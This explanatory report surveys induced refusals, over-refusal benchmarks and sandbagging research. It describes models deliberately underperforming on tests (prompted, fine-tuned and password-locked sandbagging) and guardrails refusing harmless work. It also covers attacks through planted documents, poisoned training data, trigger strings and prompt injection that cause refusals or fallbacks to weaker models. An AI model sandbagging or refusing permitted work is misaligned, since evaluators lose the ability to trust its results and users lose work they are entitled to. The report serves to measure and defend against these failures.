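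DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. It often planned the program in its reasoning and then declined in its answer. Since CrowdStrike had removed the outside filters, the model must have learned this in training.

The study doesn't show that anyone intended the code to be insecure. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Its suggested explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that training on the Chinese government's political values taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that these associations made its code less secure.

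CrowdStrike put the words in the system prompt, which an outsider usually can't edit. Someone might get the same effect by mentioning Tibet in a file that a coding agent reads, but nobody seems to have tested this. For now, the people most at risk are probably those the words describe. In a follow-up test, DeepSeek-R1 built a working website for a Uyghur group but let anyone open the administrators' page. Its code for a football fan club had less serious flaws.

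### Models that score low on demand

Most research on sandbagging concerns tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score can reassure a developer or regulator. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that either prompts or fine-tuning could make leading models do badly on such tests while keeping their general performance. Anyone who controls a model's prompts or fine-tuning could therefore make it look safer, or less useful, than it is.

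Prompts are an imprecise way to lower a model's performance to a chosen level. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, asked models to answer multiple-choice questions at a set fraction of their normal ability. They also fine-tuned a small open model (4 billion parameters) on a weaker model's answers and adjusted the strength of the effect to hit each target. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

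| Requested share of normal score | Claude Opus 5 (prompted) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompted) | Small model (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8 | 97.6 | 90.2 |
| 80% | 98.0 | 96.8 | 72.2 |
| 60% | 98.0 | 91.6 | 55.9 |
| 40% | 22.4 | 12.8 | 35.6 |

The prompted models' scores hardly changed at first and then fell sharply. At still lower targets, both got only 1.2% right. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so a model that scores this low must be recognizing the right answers and avoiding them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to catch people who fake memory loss. This test catches only crude sandbagging, since a careful attacker would keep the score above what guessing would give.

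Fine-tuning brought scores to within 1.9 points of their targets on average, using extra parameters of the general kind that Anthropic had listed for Fable 5. The errors could still reveal the fine-tuning, because at the lowest scores up to 97% of the new mistakes were the same letter, whereas no ordinary model chose any letter more than 30% of the time. But Gan and colleagues found that an attacker who knows about this check can correct the bias. When the model had to call software tools, its errors looked much like those of a weaker model even without that correction.

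Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well people can detect models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours on the models and classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three normal ones, partly because the first team had given them distracting behaviors, such as using double negatives. After 80 more hours, in which it could also train the models, the second team classified two correctly.

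Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the affected test restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement alone didn't prove sandbagging. The tester also has to know which task is affected, because training on other tasks didn't work. Both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than others.

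Another method is to add small random changes to a model's parameters. This would normally be expected to make a model worse, but in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) it raised the scores of models that were sandbagging. Individual trials succeeded 61% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

Most customers of a hosted model can't use either method, because they can't change its parameters. They can regularly test the model on their own tasks with known answers and watch for a drop in accuracy. That would reveal a general decline, but it would miss one that depends on a trigger the tasks don't contain.

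## What the cases share, and whether red-teaming tests for them

The seven cases range from blunt refusals, which a user sees at once, to worse answers that a user may never notice.

| Case | What the attacker controls | What fails | Who notices | How long it lasts | Strongest evidence | Seen outside the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings and pictures that set off a guardrail | A prompt template or a photo | The guardrail blocks harmless requests | The user, who can't see the cause | Until someone removes the string or picture | Llama Guard 3 blocked 98.8% of harmless prompts | No known case |
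| Planted documents | A document in a searchable database | The model declines to answer chosen questions | The user, who may believe the stated reason | Until someone deletes the document | GPT-5.2 stopped answering 68.5% to 94.5% of questions | No known case |
| Poisoned training data | A few training examples | The model refuses or writes gibberish after a trigger | Few people, since the model otherwise behaves normally | Often until someone retrains the model | Nine examples made LLaMA-3-8B refuse 80% of triggered requests | No known case |
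| Triggers in web pages and malware | A web page or file | The model stops work | The operator, sometimes hours later | Until someone clears the conversation | A test string halted an AI agent on Wikipedia | Yes, but nobody has shown that a scanner missed malware this way |
| Refusals during a cyberattack | Commands that end up in the victim's logs | Guardrails block the investigation | The investigators, at once | Until they find another model or get vetted access | Hugging Face's account of July 2026 | Yes, apparently by accident |
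| Long guardrail analysis | A page, file or message that an agent reads | The check runs slowly or times out | The user, who sees only a delay | While the text stays in the agent's history | Analyses grew 13 to 63 times as long on eight models | No known case |
| Worse answers | Text that switches the user to a weaker model | The quality of the work | Often nobody | Until the user switches back | A one-page handout moved Claude Code from Fable to Opus | Switches happen, but nobody has reported a victim of an attack |

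### A check that ignores who wrote the text

In most of these cases, a check reacts to text regardless of who wrote it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a second model, which decides whether to block the conversation. That conversation can include a stranger's words as well as the user's. Poisoned training data exploits a similar weakness during training, because a model learns from its examples no matter who supplied them.

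The cases differ widely in how much effort they take. Copying a comment into a script takes almost no effort and making a TabooRAG document takes very little, whereas tuning a blocker document or carefully choosing a set of poisoned examples takes a lot of trial and error. Outside the laboratory, people have used only the easy methods, such as a string copied from a manual or readable text about weapons. The attacker with the highest success rate in the table had the guardrail's parameters and could edit the user's template, so that rate is a poor guide to how often a real attempt would work.

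Users who notice a problem may still blame the wrong thing. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recalls that when Fable 5 returned in July after an export ban, many users insisted that it had become less capable. An outside testing firm took a day to show that the model was the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

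The problem is easy to fix when the trigger has no legitimate purpose, as with Anthropic's test string, or a planted document once someone has found it. Weapons text and attack logs are harder to deal with because guardrails are supposed to react to them.

### What developers count and what their red teams try to cause

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. Developers can count false refusals without an attack, by sending harmless requests. Testing for a refusal-inducing attack takes more work, because the team has to plant text somewhere and check whether harmless requests that used to succeed now fail.

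Anthropic measures false refusals. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the programming interface and 0.34% on claude.ai. But Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers it adds for the public, which cause many of the refusals users complain about. A separate test included the classifiers and used samples of real security-related traffic that a language model had labeled purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this traffic than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5. Neither test involved an attacker. The defensive sample may also leave out the hardest cases, because the language model might not label a log full of exploit code, like Hugging Face's, as purely defensive.

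A benchmark result gives some idea of how much the classifiers lower performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards reacted to tasks unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic's outside red-teamers were looking for harmful output. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits for known software flaws. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and reported that refusals were "consistently restrictive in cyber tasks". Restrictive refusals are a good result in a test made up of misuse attempts, but a tester who sent ordinary defensive work might report them as a problem.

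The prompt-injection tests come closer to measuring induced refusals. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if the model follows a planted instruction. The security firm Gray Swan attacked Fable 5.1 on coding tasks with Shade, a program that learns to write such instructions, and succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. Of the requests that got a valid response in the same test, the classifiers sent 95% to the older Opus 4.8. If the attacker had been trying to move the user to a weaker model, the success rate might have been closer to 95%. The coding tasks themselves probably caused some of those switches, and running them without the planted text would show how many.

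These tests also give the best evidence so far that a switch can make an agent easier to hijack. A stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1, and every success came from a reply by Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests. That implies a success rate of roughly 90% against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and did not obey the planted instruction in any of them.

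In a test of browser agents, 16% of attempts fell back to an older model, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The other eight succeeded without a fallback, so paddo overstates the result in saying that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model.

The gap between the models may partly reflect how the attacks were made. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, so both sets of attacks may work better against Opus 4.8 than against Fable. On a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks from public contests, the success rates were almost identical, at 0.06% after a fallback and 0.07% without one. But a real attacker could also practise on the older model, so the Shade results are still worrying. Adding probes that look for planted instructions cut the stronger version's success rate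 to 12.8%, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the model's system card, which again has separate parts on safeguards and prompt injection.

### The other developers

OpenAI also measures both kinds of error. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 predecessor of GPT-6.2, says the model handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The attacks OpenAI describes are jailbreaks. It says it prepared Astra for release with intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests.

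OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. If text planted by a stranger could get a user flagged, the user might then receive refusals in later conversations that didn't contain the text. This safeguard deserves a test for that risk, but nobody seems to have published one.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports few "unjustified refusals", based on automated tests, which the card distinguishes from red-teaming. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a stronger model. Its chapter on misuse safeguards discusses how much harmful activity the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, but has no separate heading for false refusals.

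### Government tests, contests and rankings

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and released the results in November. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, two of the systems gave information for building and setting off a bomb meant to kill many people, and the other two helped plan attacks on the electrical grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours. The prompts always triggered safeguards, but GAO got around them with common techniques. GAO treated refusals as obstacles to overcome, so its tests don't measure how often the systems refuse harmless requests.

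Public contests have a similar focus. The 1,804 attacks mentioned above came from competitions in which people tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unintended payments. Getting an agent to give up would not have achieved any of these.

Rankings can reward over-caution. FAR.AI, a research group, measures robustness by how much it costs to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that a higher cost means a better-defended model. By this measure alone, a model that refused everything would come first, because no amount of money would buy such a jailbreak. Cisco suggests that developers publish attack success rates with every release and hold back a model that does worse against the leading techniques. A developer could also pass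 that test by making the model refuse more, so the test also needs a limit on false refusals.

The claim that red-teaming neglects these attacks is therefore mostly right, but too broad. All three developers count false refusals in at least some of their tests, but the published work doesn't describe anyone whose job is to cause them. Academic researchers have done more, as the laboratory cases show, and AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, also checks whether an agent still completes the user's task while under attack.

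### Refusal in the NIST and OWASP lists

Security organizations have recognized attacks on availability for years, which is the best evidence against the claim of neglect. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines availability attacks broadly enough to include refusals, but it has a separate class for attacks that waste energy and time and none for induced refusals. Its examples of planted prompts include one that starts a slow background task, one that forbids the model to use a tool such as web search, and one that causes an empty reply. An empty reply is about as useful as a refusal, but the attacker gets it by instructing the model rather than by triggering a safeguard.

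OWASP, a non-profit organization that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models. The entry covers floods of long inputs, queries that use unusual amounts of computing power, attempts to run up the bill of a customer who pays per use, and copying a model by sending it huge numbers of queries. Attacks that trap a guardrail in long analysis also fit this entry.

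It doesn't fit refusals, which usually take less computing power than a full answer. Rate limits and spending caps, which OWASP recommends, would not detect them, and an operator who watched only the bill might think the system had become more efficient. Other entries on the list cover the attacker's methods, such as one on prompt injection and another on poisoned data, which OWASP says can impair a model's abilities. A company that worked through the whole list could therefore block some routes to an induced refusal without testing for one.

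### Why harmful output comes first

Developers have good reasons to spend most of their effort on harmful output. Nobody can take back weapon instructions or private data once a model has released them, whereas a user who gets a refusal can usually reword the request, try another model or ask a person. GAO's results also suggest that safeguards against harmful output still need a lot of work.

A simple calculation shows how far this argument goes. Suppose a guardrail estimates that a request has probability $p$ of being harmful. Letting a harmful request through does damage $H$, and blocking a harmless one costs $C$. Blocking is the better choice when

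$$pH > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If $H$ is 999 times $C$, the guardrail should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Blocking requests with a 0.2% chance would therefore be right, even though it would stop 499 harmless requests for every harmful one. Anthropic reasons similarly about Fable 5.1. It accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless work in return for "a wider safety margin" while it tries to make them more accurate.

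Users may also gain from this trade-off. Someone whose requests go to a weaker model 5% of the time is better off than someone who has only the weaker model. Without strict safeguards, the developer might not have released the stronger model.

### When a refusal does lasting harm

A 5% rate of false alarms is tolerable if they fall at random, but an attacker can choose where they fall, for instance on the one file a security tool most needs to read. A low threshold also helps the attacker, because the planted text only has to raise the guardrail's estimate slightly to cause a block.

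The harm done by a refusal also varies with the user. If blocking a security team during a break-in does 100 times as much harm as blocking an ordinary question, the threshold in the example rises from 0.1% to about 9%. A guardrail that has no information about the user has to apply one threshold to everyone. This is another argument for vetted access, which lets the provider set different thresholds for different users.

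Retrying often doesn't help either. Investigators who resend the same log will probably get the same block. They can change models, as Hugging Face did, but that takes time, and the intruder in that case carried out about 320 logged actions an hour on its busiest day. A refusal can also have consequences beyond the request. GAO lists account suspensions among the safeguards that its prompts triggered.

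The clearest example of how a refusal can lead to irreversible harm is a malware scanner that fails open, meaning it lets a file through when it refuses to scan it. The scan is easy to retry, but by then the malware may have stolen passwords and access keys. The Shade results suggest a similar danger for agents when a safeguard moves the work to an older model, which then obeys the attacker.

The medical argument is plausible but has less evidence. Someone who asks how to recognize an overdose may not have time to try another chatbot, and Wu and colleagues showed that poisoned training data can make small models refuse such questions. Nobody seems to have documented a case in which an induced refusal harmed a patient. It also isn't always clear which answer is harmful. Anthropic describes a test in which Fable 5.1 declined to give a dose for injecting a drug but explained how to make injection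 safer. The company counted this as a failure under its deliberately strict grading, although such advice can prevent infections.

These cases suggest that red teams should record induced refusals, though they don't show that such refusals deserve as much attention as harmful output. Recording them would take little extra work where the attacks are already running. Gray Swan logged every switch to an older model in its tests, so it would mainly need to run the same tasks without the planted text.

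Developers act on false refusals when they measure them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. No developer seems to have published a comparable figure for refusals caused by an attacker.

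## Measuring harmful compliance and false refusal together

Any test that uses only harmful requests, like FAR.AI's ranking, gives its top score to a model that refuses everything. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". If a test uses only harmless requests, a model that helps with everything, including harmful requests, could get the top score.

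Ordinary models can produce misleading scores in the same way. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tried to get dangerous help from 14 models in English and in Korean. Switching to Korean lowered the risk score by about 10 points out of 100 on average, but some models also refused more harmless requests in Korean, up to roughly twice as many. The improvement was partly real, since 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean when they didn't refuse.

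### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games. To catch models that answer everything, Röttger and colleagues added 200 unsafe prompts that differ from the harmless ones by only a few words. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". They read every reply themselves and counted full and partial refusals separately. In a typical partial refusal, the model warns the user about the dangers of killing time at an airport and then suggests some ways to do it.

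In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without its original system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. A Mistral model refused almost none of the harmless prompts, but it complied with more unsafe ones than any other model tested. GPT-4 did best overall, fully refusing 6.4% of the harmless prompts and all but one of the unsafe ones.

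XSTest has since become too easy. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page, part of a database of AI tests, marks it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, built a larger and harder test automatically:

1. Mixtral, an open model with few restrictions, wrote harmful requests in ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
2. Mixtral rewrote each one as five requests that sound dangerous but are harmless.
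3. Three other models judged the results, and the researchers kept those that a majority called safe.

This produced 80,000 prompts. About 1,000 of them form a hard set of prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Cui and colleagues also included 600 harmful prompts and tested 32 models. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts usually also refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). Most models apparently became safer by refusing more prompts of both kinds.

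*aiXamine* (2026), from August, has more recent scores on both tests and on two similar ones, OKTest and WildGuard. A higher score is better.

| Model | OKTest | OR-Bench | WildGuard | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 98.9 | 91.2 | 98.8 | 88.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 98.6 | 67.4 | 95.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 65.9 | 95.3 | 93.5 |
| Claude 4.5 | 91.4 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 80.9 |

GPT-5 has the best XSTest score of these four models and the worst OR-Bench score, so a developer could make it look cautious or permissive by choosing the test. The XSTest column may not measure false refusal alone. Gemini 3's score, 88.89% before rounding, matches 400 out of 450 prompts but is impossible with only the 250 safe prompts, where each is worth 0.4 points. *aiXamine* therefore seems to have scored the unsafe prompts too, in which case a low score could mean that a model refused too much or too little.

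All these tests measure accidental mistakes. In the planted-document experiments described earlier, GPT-5.2 stopped answering most of its test questions, including one about brands of tea. Few of those questions would qualify for OR-Bench, because they don't sound dangerous. A model could therefore do very well on an over-refusal benchmark and still be easy to attack.

### Risk and over-refusal in the same test

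*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) combines a jailbreak test with an over-refusal test. Human experts wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and paired each with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. In one pair, the adversarial prompt is a request to retell a 1950 robbery in Boston, updated so that the thieves defeat modern security systems. The harmless prompt is a request for only an account of the robbery.

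Each adversarial prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether it names specific chemicals for making explosives. Three models answer each question, and the majority answer is used. The percentage of "yes" answers is the reply's harm score, and the average harm score over all adversarial prompts is the tested model's risk score. The tested model's over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts it refuses, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

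Scale AI, the company behind the test, also publishes a leaderboard. The version of Scale AI's *Fortress* page from September 2025 gives both scores, and lower is better for each:

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.68 | 1.58 |
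| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

The leaderboard ranks models by risk alone, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared first place even though it refused a fifth of the harmless prompts. Many users would prefer Claude Opus 4, which had nearly twice the risk score but refused less than a tenth as many harmless prompts.

Scale AI's current *Fortress* page gives risk scores of 13.43 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 14.24 for Gemini 4 Neon and 15.60 for Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are between 1.4 and 1.9 points, so the ranking of these three is unreliable. The table that lists both risk and false refusal scores still has no models newer than mid-2025, so it is unclear how much harmless work the new models refuse.

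The scoring also has a loophole for prompts that some developers' filters block before the model can reply. If a blocked prompt is adversarial, Scale AI gives the system a harm score of 0, the best possible. If it is harmless, Scale AI doesn't count the block as a refusal. A filter that blocked every prompt would therefore get a perfect risk score with no over-refusals on record. Scale AI says these blocks often persist when it tries again, so they aren't just temporary errors. The rule especially favors systems like Claude Fable, where a separate guardrail does much of the blocking. Counting blocked harmless prompts as refusals would close the loophole.

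FORTRESS also leaves out hacking, because its designers found it hard to set an objective risk threshold for it. Defenders have complained about refusals more on hacking than on any other subject.

### Task success under attack

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 97 tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. It combines these tasks with malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files to make 629 test cases. It measures how often the agent completes its task without an attack, how often it completes the task under attack, and how often it does what the attacker wants.

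Debenedetti and colleagues suggest reading the second measure as robustness to denial of service. Most models completed 10 to 25 percentage points fewer tasks under attack. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page, which describes a version for another testing framework, lists two results from the original leaderboard:

| Model | Date | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacker's goal met |
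|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 88.7% | 77.3% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | June 2024 | 69.1% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

Claude's success rate fell by 11.4 points, although the attacker succeeded in only 7.3% of cases. In some cases, then, the agent probably failed its task without obeying the attacker, so the user lost out and the attacker gained nothing. (The comparison is rough because the two success rates don't weight every task equally.)

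However, the second measure mixes denial of service with obedience to the attacker. If an agent completes the user's task but also carries out the attacker's instruction, AgentDojo counts the case as a failure. To separate the two problems, a tester would have to record whether the agent finished the user's task, obeyed the attacker, or stopped.

The main attack in these results tells the agent to do another job first. An attacker who wanted the agent to refuse would write something different, perhaps a request for help with a crime. Researchers can test how well such text works by running it as an attack in AgentDojo and measuring the drop in completed tasks.

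One defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tried shows why this is worth testing. A detector scanned everything the agent read and stopped the agent if it found a prompt injection. This protects against an attacker who wants to steal data, but an attacker who only wants to stop the agent can do so by planting an injection that the detector will find. The detector also raised so many false alarms that agents completed far fewer tasks even without an attack.

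The more recent *StepGuard* (2026) also records both attack success and completed tasks when it tests a guardrail that screens an agent's actions. Besides AgentDojo, it uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so a guardrail that blocked everything suggested by outside text would presumably do badly on it.

### Six conditions to test

A fuller test would use harmless and harmful requests and send each kind without an attack, with a jailbreak, and with a refusal-inducing attack.

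| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Accidental refusals (XSTest, OR-Bench, FORTRESS) | Compliance with plain harmful requests (XSTest, OR-Bench) |
| Jailbreak | Refusals triggered by the style of a jailbreak (none of the four tests) | Successful jailbreaks (FORTRESS) |
| Refusal-inducing attack | Refusals the attacker causes (AgentDojo could measure some) | Side effects, such as a stalled guardrail that lets the request through (none of the four tests) |

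People sometimes put innocent questions into the role-play that jailbreaks use, and a model may refuse them because of the style alone. FORTRESS can't detect this, because its harmless prompts drop the jailbreak style along with the harmful aim. When Lee and colleagues removed the jailbreak wording from their harmful requests, the models complied with 9.6% of them on average, which shows how much of the risk depends on the wording.

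A guardrail that blocks everything also blocks harmful requests, but the last condition in the table is still worth testing. If planted text makes the guardrail time out and the software fails open, the harmful request gets through. Users who keep losing legitimate work may also switch the guardrail off, as with the spam filter.

The induced refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system normally answers but refuses once they contain the planted text. Models can respond differently to the same request, so the tester should also repeat some requests without the attack. If the system refuses 2% of these on the second try, about 2 points of the measured rate did not come from the attack.

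The tester should also record how long each answer takes, not just the average, because a few checks can be extremely slow, as the tests in *From Shield to Target* showed. The error counts should include timeouts, because a timeout that blocks a harmless request is a false refusal, and one that lets a harmful request through may lead to harmful compliance.

Answer quality is harder to compare fairly. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and planted text then makes it refuse the 20 it got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 80% to 100%, though its answers have not improved. A fair comparison uses only questions that the system answers both with and without the attack, and reports refusals separately.

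### Turning two error rates into one score

Many guardrails give each request a score and block those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. A perfect guardrail would reach the top left corner, where it blocks every harmful request and no harmless ones. One that scores requests at random would follow the diagonal.

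Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect guardrail and 0.5 for guessing. But most of that area comes from thresholds nobody would use. If a service handles a million requests, almost all harmless, a false positive rate of 10% means about 100,000 wrongful blocks. Only the far left of the curve matters in practice, and two guardrails with the same area can differ greatly there. An attack also changes the curve, because planted text raises the scores of harmless requests, so a curve drawn from ordinary traffic won't show how the guardrail performs under attack.

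Youden's J reduces one point on the curve to a single number:

$$J = \text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}$$

It is 1 for a perfect guardrail and 0 for one that blocks everything, so it avoids the problem at the start of this section. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market*, by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, provides figures for an example. In early 2025, the team sent 123 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 harmless prompts to the guardrails of three cloud platforms, which it doesn't name. These are the results for the filters that check incoming prompts:

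| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.8% | 0.1% | 0.527 |
| 2 | 91.1% | 0.6% | 0.905 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 13.1% | 0.796 |

Platform 2 has the highest J. Platform 3 caught only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 and wrongly blocked 125 more harmless prompts. However, Unit 42 tested every platform only at its strictest settings, so the results give one point on each platform's curve. With looser settings, Platform 3 might do as well as Platform 2 or better.

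Youden's J ignores how rare harmful requests are and how much damage each error does. A cost-weighted loss includes both. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and $H$ and $C$ are again the costs of a miss and a wrongful block, the average loss per request is

$$L = \pi\,(1-\text{TPR})\,H + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\;C$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the special case where $\pi H = (1-\pi)C$, this simplifies to

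$$L = \pi H\,(1-J)$$

so the guardrail with the highest J also has the lowest loss. But if one request in 10,000 is harmful, this case requires $H$ to be 9,999 times $C$. Anyone who uses J to choose a guardrail for such traffic is in effect assuming that one miss is as bad as 9,999 wrongful blocks.

The best platform depends on how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful block. When one request in 10,000 is harmful, Platform 1 has the lowest loss if a miss is less than about 130 times as bad as a wrongful block. Platform 2 is best from there up to about 77,000 times, and Platform 3 is best above that.

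A weighted loss at least shows its assumptions, but someone still has to choose the costs. Lee and colleagues deal with part of this problem by weighting dangerous information from 1 to 3 according to its severity. If $w_i$ is the weight of question $i$ about a reply, and $y_i$ is 1 when the reply contains the harmful content and 0 when it doesn't, the reply's risk is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

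With six questions weighted 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, a reply that contains only the two most serious items scores 50%, and one that contains only the two mildest scores 17%. Without weights, both would score 33%. Weighting improves the estimate of harm but does not measure how bad a false refusal is. Lee and colleagues report false refusals separately.

How much harm a miss does also depends on what other models would do. Knight and colleagues calculated that an attacker who sends each prompt to whichever of their 26 models gives the most harmful answer would get a risk score of 89.0, compared with 14.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. When another model will readily answer, a refusal by Claude prevents less harm than Claude's own score suggests.

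### An attack on one request in a hundred

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its guardrail blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

Suppose an attacker gets a string into 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000, and the string causes a block 97% of the time. That rate is close to the success rate of the English-word strings on Llama Guard 3, though reaching 1% of a service's traffic would be difficult. The guardrail blocks about 9,700 of the affected requests, including around 50 that it would have blocked anyway. In the weighted loss, a miss counts as 1,000 and a wrongful block counts as 1.

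| | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 5,000 | 14,650 |
| False positive rate | 0.50% | 1.47% |
| Youden's J | 0.945 | 0.935 |
| Total weighted loss | 10,000 | 19,650 |

Wrongful blocks nearly triple, but J falls by only 0.01. The weighted loss almost doubles, which reflects the damage better. If a miss were weighted at 10,000 instead, the loss would rise by just 18%, from 55,000 to 64,650, so the choice of weights can also make an attack look small.

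The table does not show who the victims are. If all the affected requests come from one company, that company loses 97% of its service while the overall false positive rate rises by less than one percentage point.

A smaller attack could go unnoticed in the totals. If the attacker reached only 100 requests from one customer, the guardrail would block about 97 more requests than usual. The normal total of 5,000 blocks would vary by about 70 either way by chance, so an extra 97 wouldn't stand out. But if the operator counted blocks for each customer, it would easily notice that 97 of one customer's 100 requests had been blocked.

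### Who decides what is harmless

Every false refusal rate depends on someone's judgement that the refused requests were harmless. OR-Bench includes a request for safe and legal ways to bring prohibited items into a secure area for a demonstration. Some people would want a model to answer this request, and others would want it to ask a few questions first.

Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges. In a check against human labels, these models together wrongly approved 16% of harmful prompts and wrongly rejected 4% of safe ones. If a tenth of the candidates were harmful, about 1.8% of the approved prompts would be too:

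$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.16}{0.1 \times 0.16 + 0.9 \times 0.96} \approx 0.018$$

That would be around 1,450 of the 80,000 prompts, and a model that rightly refused them would lose points. Cui and colleagues say the real share is lower because fewer than a tenth of the candidates were harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard set, though, because it includes only prompts that several leading models refused, and models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts.

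The choice of judges also affects the results. Cui and colleagues rejected Claude 3 Opus as a judge because it was too conservative and disagreed with the other judges. Opus then refused 91% of the hard prompts. That may well be over-caution, but by excluding Opus they had already settled the disagreement in favour of the less cautious models. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88% of the hard prompts even though it was one of the judges. It may have been outvoted on some of them, but a model can also label a prompt safe and still refuse it.

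### Judges that miss partial refusals

A program that labels each reply "refused" or "answered" has no good label for a partial refusal. If Röttger and colleagues had counted partial refusals as answers, Llama 2's refusal rate would have been 38% instead of almost 60%. In their study of student defenders, Campbell and colleagues distinguish outright refusals, polite deflections and vague help, but combine all three in their main results. Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary" because a model can often help with part of a request.

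Even a simple refusal label can be wrong often enough to affect comparisons between models. GPT-4o-mini, the refusal judge in FORTRESS, agreed with human labels 95.5% of the time. Its published precision and recall imply that it mistook about 4% of answers for refusals, which is more than the over-refusal score of most models in the table above. Some models score below 2%, so the judge must make fewer of these mistakes on the benchmark itself, but a one-point gap between two models still probably means little.

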